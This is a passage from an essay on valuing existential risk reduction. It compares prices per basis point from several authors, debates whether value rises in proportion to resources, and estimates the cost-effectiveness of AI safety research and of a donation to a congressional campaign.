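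### Where cost-benefit analysis and existential risk come apart

A government that follows cost-benefit analysis won't rank projects by how much existential risk they avert. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century, but only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe. Preventing nuclear war therefore saves many lives for the money but averts relatively few basis points of existential risk. A donor who counts basis points would move some of that money to reducing risks from AI and engineered pandemics.

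A refuge for a few thousand people might let them rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe, but it would save hardly anyone. Cost-benefit analysis can still support refuges if citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. Shulman and Thornley calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, enough for extensive refuges.

They argue that the government should stop there. A policy that gave overwhelming weight to future generations could justify very high taxes and deep cuts to medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. They object for the same reason to Matheny's approach to asteroids, which includes future generations in a project's benefits and then applies the government's usual limit on the cost of saving a life. That limit reflects what people will pay to protect themselves, and a government that funded every project justified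 this way would spend more than most citizens would accept.

Shulman and Thornley also think that longtermists would lose little by accepting these limits, because the best projects pass the test anyway and the rest would do less good once the best were in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance alone removes half a percentage point, but halving the other afterwards removes only a quarter of a point. The argument is convincing while governments spend so little, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk would remain after all the projects that pass.

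The test also depends on who is paying. A $1 trillion programme that reduced the risk by the same 10 basis points would, on the cautious figures, be too expensive for the United States alone, but it could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### Why prices per basis point differ so much

In 2021, effective altruists discussed how much to pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). NunoSempere collected their answers, along with some other estimates. The estimates vary mostly because people meant different things by a dollar of value.

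A contributor called Khorton answered $3.5 billion, the cost of saving 0.01% of seven billion people at $5,000 each. NunoSempere's own answer at the time was at least $70 billion. It also used $5,000 per person, but counted that amount again for every future year, discounted by 5% a year, which makes the total 20 times as large.

In an interview, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, gave a figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of existential risk reduced. NunoSempere points out that Cotra used the figure to show that such spending could beat global health, and that a donor might still find basis points for far less. Even the comparison with global health depends on counting future generations, because $20 billion for 800,000 lives is $25,000 per life, five times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets.

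The contributor Linch gave a range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point of risk reduction, based on a rough sense of which grants were available. This is an estimate of the marginal price, so it doesn't contradict Khorton's estimate of what a basis point is worth. Reducing risk by a basis point can be worth as much as $3.5 billion of malaria nets and still cost only $100 million.

| Estimate | Price per basis point | What it measures |
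|---|---|---|
| Jones's value of life, Americans only | $330 billion | What society would pay |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious figures | $65 billion (global catastrophe) | What society would pay |
| NunoSempere in 2021 | $70 billion or more | Comparison with global health |
| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | Comparison with global health |
| Khorton | $3.5 billion | Comparison with global health |
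| Linch | $100 million to $1 billion | Marginal price |
| NunoSempere's ceiling | $3 billion | Upper limit on the marginal price |
| NunoSempere's floor | $5.4 million | Lower limit on the marginal price |

The floor comes from dividing all the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk. NunoSempere estimated the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century, which gives an average of $5.4 million per basis point.

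To see why this is a floor, suppose funders have $7 billion and the risk is 14%, or 1,400 basis points, which works out to $5 million per basis point. If the funders refuse to pay more than that for any basis point, they can only spend all their money by removing all the risk. Otherwise they will have both money and risk left over, and they should have been willing to pay more. NunoSempere concludes that funders should eagerly support any project that costs less than the floor.

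The exact figure depends on what one averages, for the same reason as in the two-world example. Averaging the basis points that $1 million buys, rather than the dollars that a basis point costs, gives a floor of about $3.5 million. The median is $4.2 million either way. The inputs are also out of date, because NunoSempere wrote the analysis a few years before publishing it in July 2026. If funders had $100 billion and the risk were still 14%, the floor would be about $71 million.

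To estimate the ceiling, NunoSempere imagines the largest effort humanity could plausibly make against a danger like misaligned AI, a "mega Manhattan project". It would employ 10 to 100 million people at $20,000 to $200,000 a year for 5 to 50 years, and lower the risk from 100% to zero. Values near the middle of each range (32 million people earning $63,000 a year for 16 years) give a total cost of about $32 trillion, or about $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points of risk removed.

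NunoSempere would reject a project that costs more than this per basis point, because it couldn't solve the problem even if all of humanity adopted it. This limit is a useful warning sign but not a strict rule. NunoSempere acknowledges that what humanity as a whole could pay doesn't logically bind a small group of donors who care more about the future. The cost per basis point also depends on the starting risk. If that risk were 20% instead of 100%, the same project would avert only 2,000 basis points, at about $16 billion each.

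The ceiling is almost 600 times the floor, so the range is too wide to settle most decisions. NunoSempere also proposes a benchmark between the two, based on the cost of averting risk through AI safety research.

A project that costs more than the ceiling can still be a good use of public money. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs $40 billion for each basis point by which it reduces the risk of global catastrophe on their cautious figures, and $8 billion on their better estimate. A donor with $1 billion should fund something else, but the United States government would still save American lives for less than it usually pays.

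### The value of the AI safety field

Stein-Perlman estimates that a year of work by all AI safety nonprofits is worth about 50 billion marginal dollars, although these organisations spend only about $1 billion a year. The estimate can be higher than their spending because it measures what donors would have to spend, at the current marginal price, to do the same amount of good again.

If this is right, the average dollar in the field does 50 times as much good as an additional dollar. Diminishing returns would explain some of the difference. Some of the best people may also be worth far more than their salaries, and extra money can't easily find more people like them.

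$50 billion is still a lot, judging by the prices above. At Linch's lower price of $100 million per basis point, a year of the field's work worth $50 billion would lower existential risk by 5 percentage points. At the $20 million per basis point that the reply to Kwa implied, it would lower the risk by 25 percentage points. NunoSempere's highest estimate for everything the AI safety community had achieved was 2 percentage points. If the $50 billion is right, a marginal basis point therefore probably costs closer to $1 billion, in which case a year of the field's work averts half a percentage point.

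Stein-Perlman uses the figure to value individual researchers. Someone responsible for one five-thousandth of the field's value is worth $10 million a year. If that researcher left for a better-paid job in order to donate the extra income, they would have to donate $10 million a year to do as much good. But Stein-Perlman warns against applying this to new recruits, who tend to add much less than the people already in the field.

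A contributor to *Money vs talent putting numbers on the tradeoff* likewise suggested that great engineers are often worth more than $10 million a year on the right project, based on a few extremely uncertain estimates. The contributor also valued Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor and later convicted of fraud, at more than $100 million a year.

Even if such a valuation is right, it doesn't determine what salary a charity should offer. The same contributor cautioned that valuing an engineer at $10 million wouldn't justify a project to recruit engineers for $1 million a year, because such policies often have hidden costs. For example, existing staff might ask for the same pay, and the charity would then spend far more for the same work.

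## Whether value rises in proportion to resources

Kwa's price for a galaxy is a useful benchmark only for people who think that two galaxies are about twice as good as one. On this proportional view, using twice as many resources in the same way does twice as much good. Total utilitarians, who add up everybody's wellbeing, have to accept it, because twice as many galaxies can support twice as many equally happy people.

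Many people would say that value levels off as resources grow, so that the ten-billionth thriving planet adds very little compared with the first. Others care less about how many resources humanity controls than about how it uses them, since the best uses of a galaxy might be thousands of times better than ordinary ones.

### Two ways to gain one per cent

Suppose humanity is certain to keep half of all future resources and use them well, and a project raises that share to 51%. Now suppose instead that humanity will keep either everything or nothing, and a project raises the chance of keeping everything from 50% to 51%. In expectation, each project adds 1% of all future resources. If value rises in proportion to resources, with nothing worth 0 and everything worth 1, each project adds 0.01 in expected value.

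If value is the square root of the share of future resources, raising a secure share from 50% to 51% raises value from 0.707 to 0.714, a gain of about 0.007. Raising the chance of keeping everything by one percentage point still adds 0.01, because keeping everything is worth 1 and keeping nothing is worth 0. The project that averts a catastrophe is therefore about 40% better than the one that raises the secure share, though both add the same expected amount of future resources.

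*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines such values using gambles. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. Someone with the square-root view would give up a guaranteed half of the universe for a gamble on all of it only if the chance of winning was at least 71%, while on the proportional view a 50% chance is enough.

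Levelling off doesn't always favour work against catastrophes. If value rises with the square root of the secure share, raising that share from 10% to 11% adds 0.015, which is more than 0.01. A one-point increase adds more than 0.01 whenever the secure share starts below about a quarter. A donor who buys a millionth of the universe and uses it well adds 0.7 millionths of the total value if people already use half of the universe well, but 1,000 millionths if they use none of it well.

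For people who care mostly about how humanity uses its resources, both projects could be nearly worthless. Suppose the best use of a galaxy is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary use, and humanity would put all its resources to ordinary use. Each project would then add only 0.00001. Persuading the owners of 1% of the universe to switch to the best use would add almost 0.01, about a thousand times as much.

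### How early value would have to level off

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war and very little animal suffering. On the proportional view, this society would achieve almost none of the possible value if it stayed in the solar system, since even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of it. A 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would therefore be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, a consequence that few people like.

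The gamble would still be better if value rose with the square root of resources. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so using one of them well would be worth only 10^-11 as much as using them all well. For common-sense utopia to be worth even half as much as the best feasible future, value has to start levelling off before humanity leaves the solar system. If it does, raising a secure share of the universe from 50% to 51% is worth practically nothing, and nearly all that matters is avoiding a catastrophe.

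Such a low ceiling is hard to defend. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, alien civilisations count too. Suppose they make good use of a million times the resources that humanity could ever reach. If value is the square root of resources, the project that raises humanity's secure share and the project that raises its chance of keeping everything now each add 0.000005. The curve is almost straight over the small range that humanity can affect, so someone with this view should choose between projects as they would if value were proportional to resources.

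The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. This creates a problem with very bad futures, because ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad, though ten wonderful worlds may not seem ten times as good as one. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if value has a low ceiling but no floor, the worst feasible future is more than 10^22 times as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, a conclusion that people who trust common sense would not want.

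A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the article, replies that large numbers of lives worse than nothing are very unlikely as long as people can choose to end their lives. Digital beings whose owners decide when they run wouldn't have that choice, and a very unlikely outcome can still be far more probable than one in 10^22.

### The case for all or nothing

Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the rule depends on a claim it calls Dichotomy: the future will almost certainly be either near-best or near-worthless, and nothing anyone does can produce an outcome in between. If Dichotomy were true, it would be impossible to secure half of the universe, and every project that mattered would work by changing the probability of getting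 all of it.

A low ceiling on value would support Dichotomy, because almost any decent society would come close to it. Dichotomy might also hold because societies good enough to survive may go on to discover what is best and do it. People rich enough to own galaxies would eventually run out of selfish things to buy, so even those who care only slightly about doing good might spend nearly all of their wealth on it.

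But some selfish desires have no limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than anyone else, and people with moral aims may use their galaxies to build endless temples to their god. A permanent dictator could learn what was best and not care, or avoid moral arguments to keep from changing their mind. The commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than pursue a fixed aim such as helping chickens, should come to agree as they share evidence. This is plausible, but such people may not be in power.

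The last reason is that the best use of resources may be so good that every other future is worth almost nothing by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes this precise by requiring other positive uses to be, on average, less than a thousandth as good as the best ones. Most of the evidence comes from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, perceived brightness and loudness rise roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure does too.

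The article also offers readers a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years that feel neither good nor bad. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten good years doesn't think the best possible experience is 1,000 times better than the best they have had.

Human preferences may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. Humans faced stronger evolutionary pressure to feel intense pain than intense joy, because an animal can die in minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on how much more valuable the best uses of resources are than the rest. MacAskill worked on that paper and on an earlier piece with Moorhouse, in which they thought a very large gap was likely.

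### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if one of these arguments is right, different groups may divide the universe between them. If the groups that make the best use of resources hold 30% of the galaxies, the future has at least 30% of its possible value, which is neither near-best nor near-worthless. People today might be able to raise that share slightly without changing the probability of any catastrophe.

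The commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that division among a vast number of groups could support Dichotomy instead. Suppose 10,000 groups get equal shares of resources, and each has an independent 10% chance of using its share well. Together they will almost certainly use between 9% and 11% of the resources well, so every future in which humanity survives is worth about the same. This is a good point about chance variation between futures, but people could still change the average. If better rules for settling space raised each group's chance to 12%, the future would be a fifth better.

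Uncertainty is also a problem for Dichotomy, because someone who thinks it is probably true but gives some weight to futures of middling value doesn't have an all-or-nothing distribution overall. Their choices could still be close to all-or-nothing if far more were at stake when Dichotomy is true than when it is false. For example, a theory on which the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than ordinary uses might outweigh a more likely theory on which it is only ten times better.

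*Beyond Existential Risk* objects that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. A theory with a ratio of 100,000 would outweigh the one with 1,000, and a theory with a ratio of ten billion would outweigh both, unless their probabilities fell as fast as the stakes rose. Comparing the stakes also requires a common scale for different moral theories, the difficulty Tomasik found with humans and elephants. If we set the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0 on every theory, no theory has more at stake than another.

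### What a count of catastrophes leaves out

Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. A project *x* changes these from their baseline values, marked *b*, and its total value is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

A count of basis points measures only the change in *P*. If Dichotomy is true, *K* barely changes and the count is enough to rank projects. Otherwise, a harmful project can count as an improvement, like the surveillance system that averted as much risk as the vaccine programme. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would end a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% worse by entrenching authoritarian control. If *K* starts at 1, the net loss is 0.04.

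There may also be more room to improve *K* than *P*. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe (*P*) but would then achieve only 10% of the possible value (*K*). Removing all the risk would raise expected value from 0.09 to 0.10, while doubling *K* would raise it to 0.18. This doesn't mean that doubling *K* would cost less.

A sceptic could reply that extinction is permanent while most other changes fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways other changes might last. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking the copies against backups, and the owners of star systems may be able to hold them against much stronger attackers. According to the article, such a permanent lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. The commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that AIs would stay that constant, because new evidence could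 change what their goals mean to them. Even if the sceptic is right, existential catastrophes would be the wrong thing to count, since an AI takeover that kills everyone still leaves a civilisation of AIs.

Another comment on *Against Maxipok* defends the rule in a weaker form. Bostrom only called it a rule of thumb, and most lasting mistakes may destroy more than 90% of the future's value, which would already make them existential catastrophes. A count of basis points would then include nearly everything important, if estimators remembered to count, say, a bad law on digital minds as a catastrophe. A further comment notes that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

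### If value is fragile

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, such as how society treats digital minds and who gets to settle space. In their simple model, five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The average future has about 3% of the maximum possible value, and even a future better than three quarters of the others has only 3.4%.

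*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that this reasoning has stronger implications than MacAskill admits. With hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one, so improving the future could be astronomically more important than surviving. The post also objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 never gives a negative number, even though a future can be worse than nothing.

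Carl Shulman drew nearly the opposite conclusion. If value is that fragile, most projects will fix one or two factors and leave many others wrong. Raising the future from 10^-10 to 10^-9 of the optimum makes it ten times better but leaves it almost worthless. Much more is at stake in worlds where people would get most things right anyway, because they are wealthy, well informed and good at bargaining. Shulman would therefore look for ways to protect such a world from disruption, for example by preventing an erratic permanent dictatorship.

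Suppose a donor thinks that a fragile world and one that would reach the optimum are equally likely. The tenfold improvement in the fragile world is worth less than 10^-9 in expectation. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one basis point is worth 0.00005, about 100,000 times as much, and nearly all of that value comes from the world that would reach the optimum. If the donor were certain of being in the fragile world, the tenfold improvement would be far better than removing all existential risk.

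MacAskill replied that the answer depends on the number of factors. With five factors at 0.5 each, multiplied together, fixing one completely raises the future's value from 3% to 6%, which is a large gain. A project could also help society get all the factors right together. If each of the five is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected value is 3% when they are independent and 50% when they always match. A more thoughtful society might get them right together, which is close to what Shulman wants to protect.

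MacAskill also accepts Shulman's argument only if a good future is easy to achieve because people would come to agree on what is best and pursue it. If a good future is easy to achieve because morality demands little, reaching 100% of the possible value may be worth less than it would be on a more demanding view.

### The same reduction in risk on different AI timelines

The value of reducing the risk of AI takeover may depend on when advanced AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be in each scenario if no AI takes over. They assumed that almost all value lies in near-best futures, and estimated the chance of reaching one by multiplying the probabilities of meeting four conditions,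 each given that the earlier ones are met.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
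| People reflect well and trade successfully with those who disagree | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

(Taylor's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but the order stays the same.) The 2027 scenario does worse than the 2035 one mainly because rapid progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 scenario does worse mainly because China is more likely to lead by then, and Taylor and MacAskill put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains a decisive advantage.

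On Taylor's figures, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.0021 in the 2027 scenario and 0.0027 in the 2035 scenario. On MacAskill's, it adds 0.00044 and 0.00068, respectively. A project aimed at the 2027 scenario therefore has to avert 29% to 54% more risk to do as much good as one aimed at the 2035 scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now would manage this. It is less convinced that donors would, because there is little time to spend large sums well, and suggests they focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

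These are rough guesses, and Taylor and MacAskill say that on a different day they might have ranked the shortest timeline highest. They also assign no value to futures that are good but not near-best, which is close to the all-or-nothing view that *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects. If futures that fell short of near-best were worth 0.3 on average, the advantage of 2035 over 2027 would shrink from 29% to 9% on Taylor's figures and from 54% to 5% on MacAskill's. Someone who thinks value levels off early should therefore care less about this difference between timelines.

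### What could change someone's mind

Thought experiments can move people toward or away from the proportional view. Someone who accepts that view but wouldn't trade a common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 99.999% chance of extinction has a reason to think that value levels off. But if value levels off across the whole universe, the good done by saving a planet depends on how many happy planets exist in galaxies nobody here will ever see. People who find that absurd have a reason to return to the proportional view.

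The answer also depends on facts. People who think the universe's total value has a ceiling should act as though value were proportional to resources if civilisations are common, but not if humanity is alone. Better evidence about how much experiences differ in intensity could show whether the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than the rest. Dichotomy would look more plausible if people with very different values came to agree after long reflection, perhaps with help from AI. A treaty that permanently divided space among rival governments would count against it, unless those governments used their shares in much the same way.

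## What estimates of research and policy work have found

People who estimate the value of AI safety research often start with the effect of the whole field and divide it among its members. Those who estimate the value of policy work more often start with a single campaign and multiply the probabilities of each step between it and a reduction in existential risk. Both methods can produce a cost per basis point of risk reduced, but they rely on different guesses.

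### The price of AI safety research

NunoSempere estimates the cost of reducing existential risk through AI safety research by dividing the field's total cost by the risk it has averted. The model assumes that the field has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points and has 300 to 10,000 people, who have worked in it for an average of 3 to 7 years at $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year.

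Suppose 2,000 people have each worked for five years at $100,000 a year, for a total of $1 billion. If they averted 40 basis points of existential risk, each basis point cost $25 million. The model's median is close, at $27 million, but its range is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

The effect on risk is the most uncertain input. NunoSempere thought the field had reduced risk somewhat, was sure the reduction was less than 5 percentage points, and settled on 2 as a reasonable upper limit. The number of workers is slightly less uncertain. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours counted 100 to 800 full-time workers in 2022, and NunoSempere allowed for growth and for useful research not labelled AI safety. SoGive, which commissioned the analysis, suspects that the field is smaller, that it has averted more risk, and that its workers have had much shorter careers, all of which would lower the estimated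 cost of reducing risk through research. It also suspects that each worker costs more, which would raise it.

The average price in the model is $94 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times the median, because in a few simulated cases the field's spending averts almost no risk. Averaging the risk averted per $1 million instead gives 0.136 basis points, or one basis point for $7.4 million. A donor who wants to avert as much risk as possible should use this second average, for the same reason as in the two-world example.

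The model counts only the good that the field has done. NunoSempere acknowledges that the field may also have done harm by showing ambitious people how powerful AI could become, and notes that the rationality community, where many people worried about AI early, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Funding only work that seems harmless, such as studying how models work internally, wouldn't prevent this harm if the attention given to safety research itself attracts people to build AI.

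### Why the next researcher adds less than the average

Dividing the field's effect by its headcount gives the effect of an average researcher, but an additional researcher will usually add less. A reader made this objection to a 2022 estimate that gave the field a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe from misaligned AI and divided the credit equally among its researchers. The reader argued that 500 people would have far more than half the chance that 1,000 would have, and suggested assuming instead that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed fraction of the risk, perhaps 5% to 10%.

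A field's average effect per person can be much larger than the effect of adding one more person. Suppose one person starts a field, which then doubles ten times to 1,024 people, and each doubling removes 5% of the remaining risk. Together the doublings remove 40% of the original risk, or about 0.039% per person. The 1,025th person removes only about 0.004%, so valuing that recruit at the field's average would overstate their effect about ninefold.

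Another reader replied that nobody knows how a field's results depend on its size. A brilliant researcher might be unable to make AI safe alone but succeed with an organisation, in which case later recruits would add more than earlier ones. This may well happen within a team, but a donor who adds one person to a field of a thousand has little reason to expect it.

New recruits may also be less able than the people already there. A training programme that had to halve its intake would presumably turn away the weakest applicants, so the last places it fills are worth less than its average place. Someone familiar with MATS, the selective programme that NunoSempere uses as an example, thought this effect was small. Each mentor there picks applicants by their own criteria, and mentors rarely compete for the same people. The sixth cohort was larger than any before it and, according to the mentors,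 more skilled.

### One career in AI safety

The first-year student who valued an AI safety career at a few million dollars a year did estimate the effect of one more person. In the calculator, the student assumed that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk. That figure comes from the reader's suggestion about the 2022 estimate, and nobody has measured it.

The calculator also allows for inexperience, counting each of the first two years of work as 0.3 of an average researcher's year and each of the next two as 0.7. The 0.3 comes from a study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output. A graduate who starts work in 2029 would have about 3.6 years before the assumed arrival of AI that can do most human work, so their whole career would amount to 1.7 quality-adjusted researcher-years. The Center for AI Safety, a research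 and advocacy organisation, has used a similar unit, the quality-adjusted research year.

The field's total is about 15,000 such years, so this career adds about one six-thousandth of a doubling. At 5% per doubling, it removes about 8 millionths of the risk. The calculator uses a risk of 0.75% and counts 30% of the reduction as the student's, because somebody equally good might otherwise have taken the job. The career therefore averts about 0.0002 basis points of risk.

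To convert this into lives, the student assumed that about 90 billion people are at stake, mostly in future generations. The career would then save about 1,700 lives in expectation. Those lives are worth about $9 million at $5,400 each, the student's adjusted figure for the best global health charities. The published total was $13.6 million. The student later mentioned in a comment a reduction of 7% per doubling rather than 5%, which would explain most of the difference.

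The same career looks much worse when measured by price per basis point. If it costs $100,000 a year, reducing existential risk by 0.0002 basis points costs about $360,000, or nearly $2 billion per basis point. That is more than the highest price in NunoSempere's range. The career still saves lives for far less than global health charities do, because so many future people are at stake.

The price also depends heavily on the 0.75% figure. The student attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The student confirmed the error and advised anyone using the calculator to enter their own numbers. At 25%, the career averts 33 times as much risk, and the price falls to just under $60 million per basis point.

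Other readers objected that the calculator leaves out the chance of doing harm. The student suggested assuming a 90% chance that each doubling cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, for an average cut of 8%. One reader thought that adjusting an input matters less than whether newcomers can first explain how past safety work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it.

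### A campaign for Congress as a chain of probabilities

Eric Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) estimates how much a donation to Bores's campaign for Congress would reduce existential risk. Bores, a New York state legislator, announced his campaign in October 2025. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Neyman was asking readers to donate, but he published every step of the estimate so that others could check it.

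The district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary will almost certainly win the seat. An extra vote in the primary matters only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly, so Neyman estimated the chance of a narrow loss and the cost of winning enough votes to reverse it.

| Step | Neyman's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance that Bores loses by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% |
| Cost of winning 1,000 more votes | $300,000 |
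| Cost of raising the chance of victory by one percentage point | $190,000 |
| The same, if early donations are twice as useful | $95,000 |
| The same, if donations also provoke some opposing spending | $105,000 |
| Effect of wise rather than unwise US government decisions on existential risk | 5 percentage points |
| Share of those decisions that belongs to Congress | 10% |
| Improvement in Congress if Bores is a member | 2% |
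| Multiplier for what Bores might do in other posts | 2 |
| Reduction in existential risk if Bores wins | 2 basis points |

The 1.6% estimate starts from a very simple model in which the winning margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, so it has a 1 in 30 chance of being under one point. Neyman gave Bores a two-thirds chance of being one of the top two candidates in such a close race and, if he was, a one-half chance of losing. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 90 chance that Bores loses by less than one point. A more detailed model put that chance at 1.45%. Neyman expected about 90,000 votes, which makes 1,000 votes slightly more than one percentage point, so he raised the estimate to 1.6%.

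Early donations count double because a candidate who raises a lot of money at the start looks more likely to win, which attracts endorsements and may keep rivals out of the race. On the day of the announcement, Neyman used a multiplier of 2.5, which brought the cost down to $85,000 per percentage point.

If each percentage point from 0% to 100% cost $105,000, a victory would cost $10.5 million. Neyman doesn't claim that this amount would buy a victory, but it expresses the marginal price. If a victory reduces risk by 2 basis points, a donation averts risk at about $5.3 million per basis point, or $4.3 million if made on the first day. A commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* who did this calculation thought the price looked fantastic.

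### How well the estimate holds up

In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) rebuilt the part of the model that ends with the election result. Dickens thought its structure was very reasonable but replaced most of the single figures with ranges. Neyman's stated uncertainty implies a 50% chance that a percentage point costs between about $49,000 and $210,000 for donations made later in 2025. Dickens's range was $36,000 to $380,000, or $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point if a victory is worth 2 basis points.

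The cost per vote was the weakest input. Neyman started from $100, a figure experts "throw around casually", and tripled it because New York is expensive and the race would be well funded. Dickens spent 15 minutes on the academic literature and found an estimate of $145 from elections in the 1990s. He also found an experiment in which campaign mail won one vote for every 12 households, which would make votes implausibly cheap. Dickens thought another 5 to 10 hours of work could improve the figure.

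Dickens did not estimate how much a seat in Congress would lower existential risk, and called that step much harder to estimate. The 5%, 10% and 2% figures are all Neyman's personal judgements. If each were half as large, a victory would avert a quarter of a basis point, and the price would rise eightfold to about $42 million.

Neyman explains where the 2% might come from. A member of Congress who prioritized AI safety could add money for it to large spending bills, improve AI laws that were already likely to pass, or sponsor new ones. He expected about $50 million a year in extra government funding for safety research if Bores won, so part of the value of this policy work is the research it pays for. The doubling at the end reflects Bores's chances of higher office, which Neyman put at 4% for the Senate, 4% for the cabinet, 2% for governor and 0.2% for president.

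The estimate can't sensibly be compared with the student's career estimate. In the student's calculator, the entire risk from AI is 0.75%, whereas Neyman thinks that wiser government decisions alone could remove 5 percentage points. A donor who compared the two directly would conclude that giving $7,000 on the first day of the campaign averts about eight times as much risk as a whole research career, but most of that gap comes from the different assumptions about risk.

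Neyman also considered how a donation might hurt the donor's job prospects. Political donations are public, and he thought the federal government might refuse to hire people who had given to Democrats. He measured both the good done by a donation and the good lost through this risk in "milliBoreses", where one milliBores is a 0.1 percentage point increase in the chance that Bores wins. Suppose *p* is the probability that a donor will seek a government job, and *r* is the good they would do there as a fraction of the good done by electing Bores. Neyman gave a technical researcher a 10% chance of being denied the job because of the donation, so the expected loss is 100*pr* milliBoreses.

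Neyman valued a policy of giving to Bores and similar candidates at 2 milliBoreses. If *p* is 10% and *r* is 3%, the loss from donating is 0.3 milliBoreses, so the researcher should donate. For someone who works on AI policy, he doubled the loss, and both *p* and *r* would probably be higher, so the decision is closer. Donors can use this unit to make the comparison without knowing how many basis points an election is worth, but they still have to guess how their own work compares with a politician's.

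### Twenty-five times a standard charity

In December 2025, Neyman wrote that a donation to the campaign that month was about 25 times as good as one to a standard AI safety charity, such as the Long-Term Future Fund. He put the figure at about 10 for donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover.

The two figures differ because Neyman also gives great weight to how good the future is if no takeover happens. He puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at 20%. Raising the first probability by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to the overall chance of an excellent future, while raising the second by one point adds 0.75. Neyman thought Bores was unusually competent and honest, qualities that would help with more than takeover risk.

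NunoSempere rejected the Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark, partly because the value of its grants might vary a hundredfold from one year to another. A donation at $5.3 million per basis point is about five times as good as one at NunoSempere's median price for research.

The advantage also depended on when people donated. The public wouldn't see January donations until April, so those donations would do less to show that the campaign was strong. Neyman thought they would be about half as effective, which would reduce the 25 to about 13.

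In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), written in April, Neyman estimated that $3,500 would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, which is at most $350,000 per point. Donors could no longer benefit from giving early, which halved the value of a donation. There was also more money in the race than he had expected, so $3,500 would win about five votes instead of 12. But the race had stayed close, which made each vote about 1.5 times as valuable. Multiplying the earlier figure of $105,000 per point by 2 and by 2.5, then dividing by 1.5, gives $350,000.

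At 2 basis points per victory, the price was now about $17.5 million per basis point, but Neyman thought a victory had become more valuable. Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict AI regulation, had made Bores its main target and spent about $2.5 million on advertisements against him. Neyman believed the group wanted to make an example of him so that other politicians would avoid the issue, and that a victory would show them they had less to fear. He also thought the attacks had brought Bores favourable press coverage and raised his chances, though the original estimate had treated opposing spending only as a disadvantage.

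### What the 2026 primary can test

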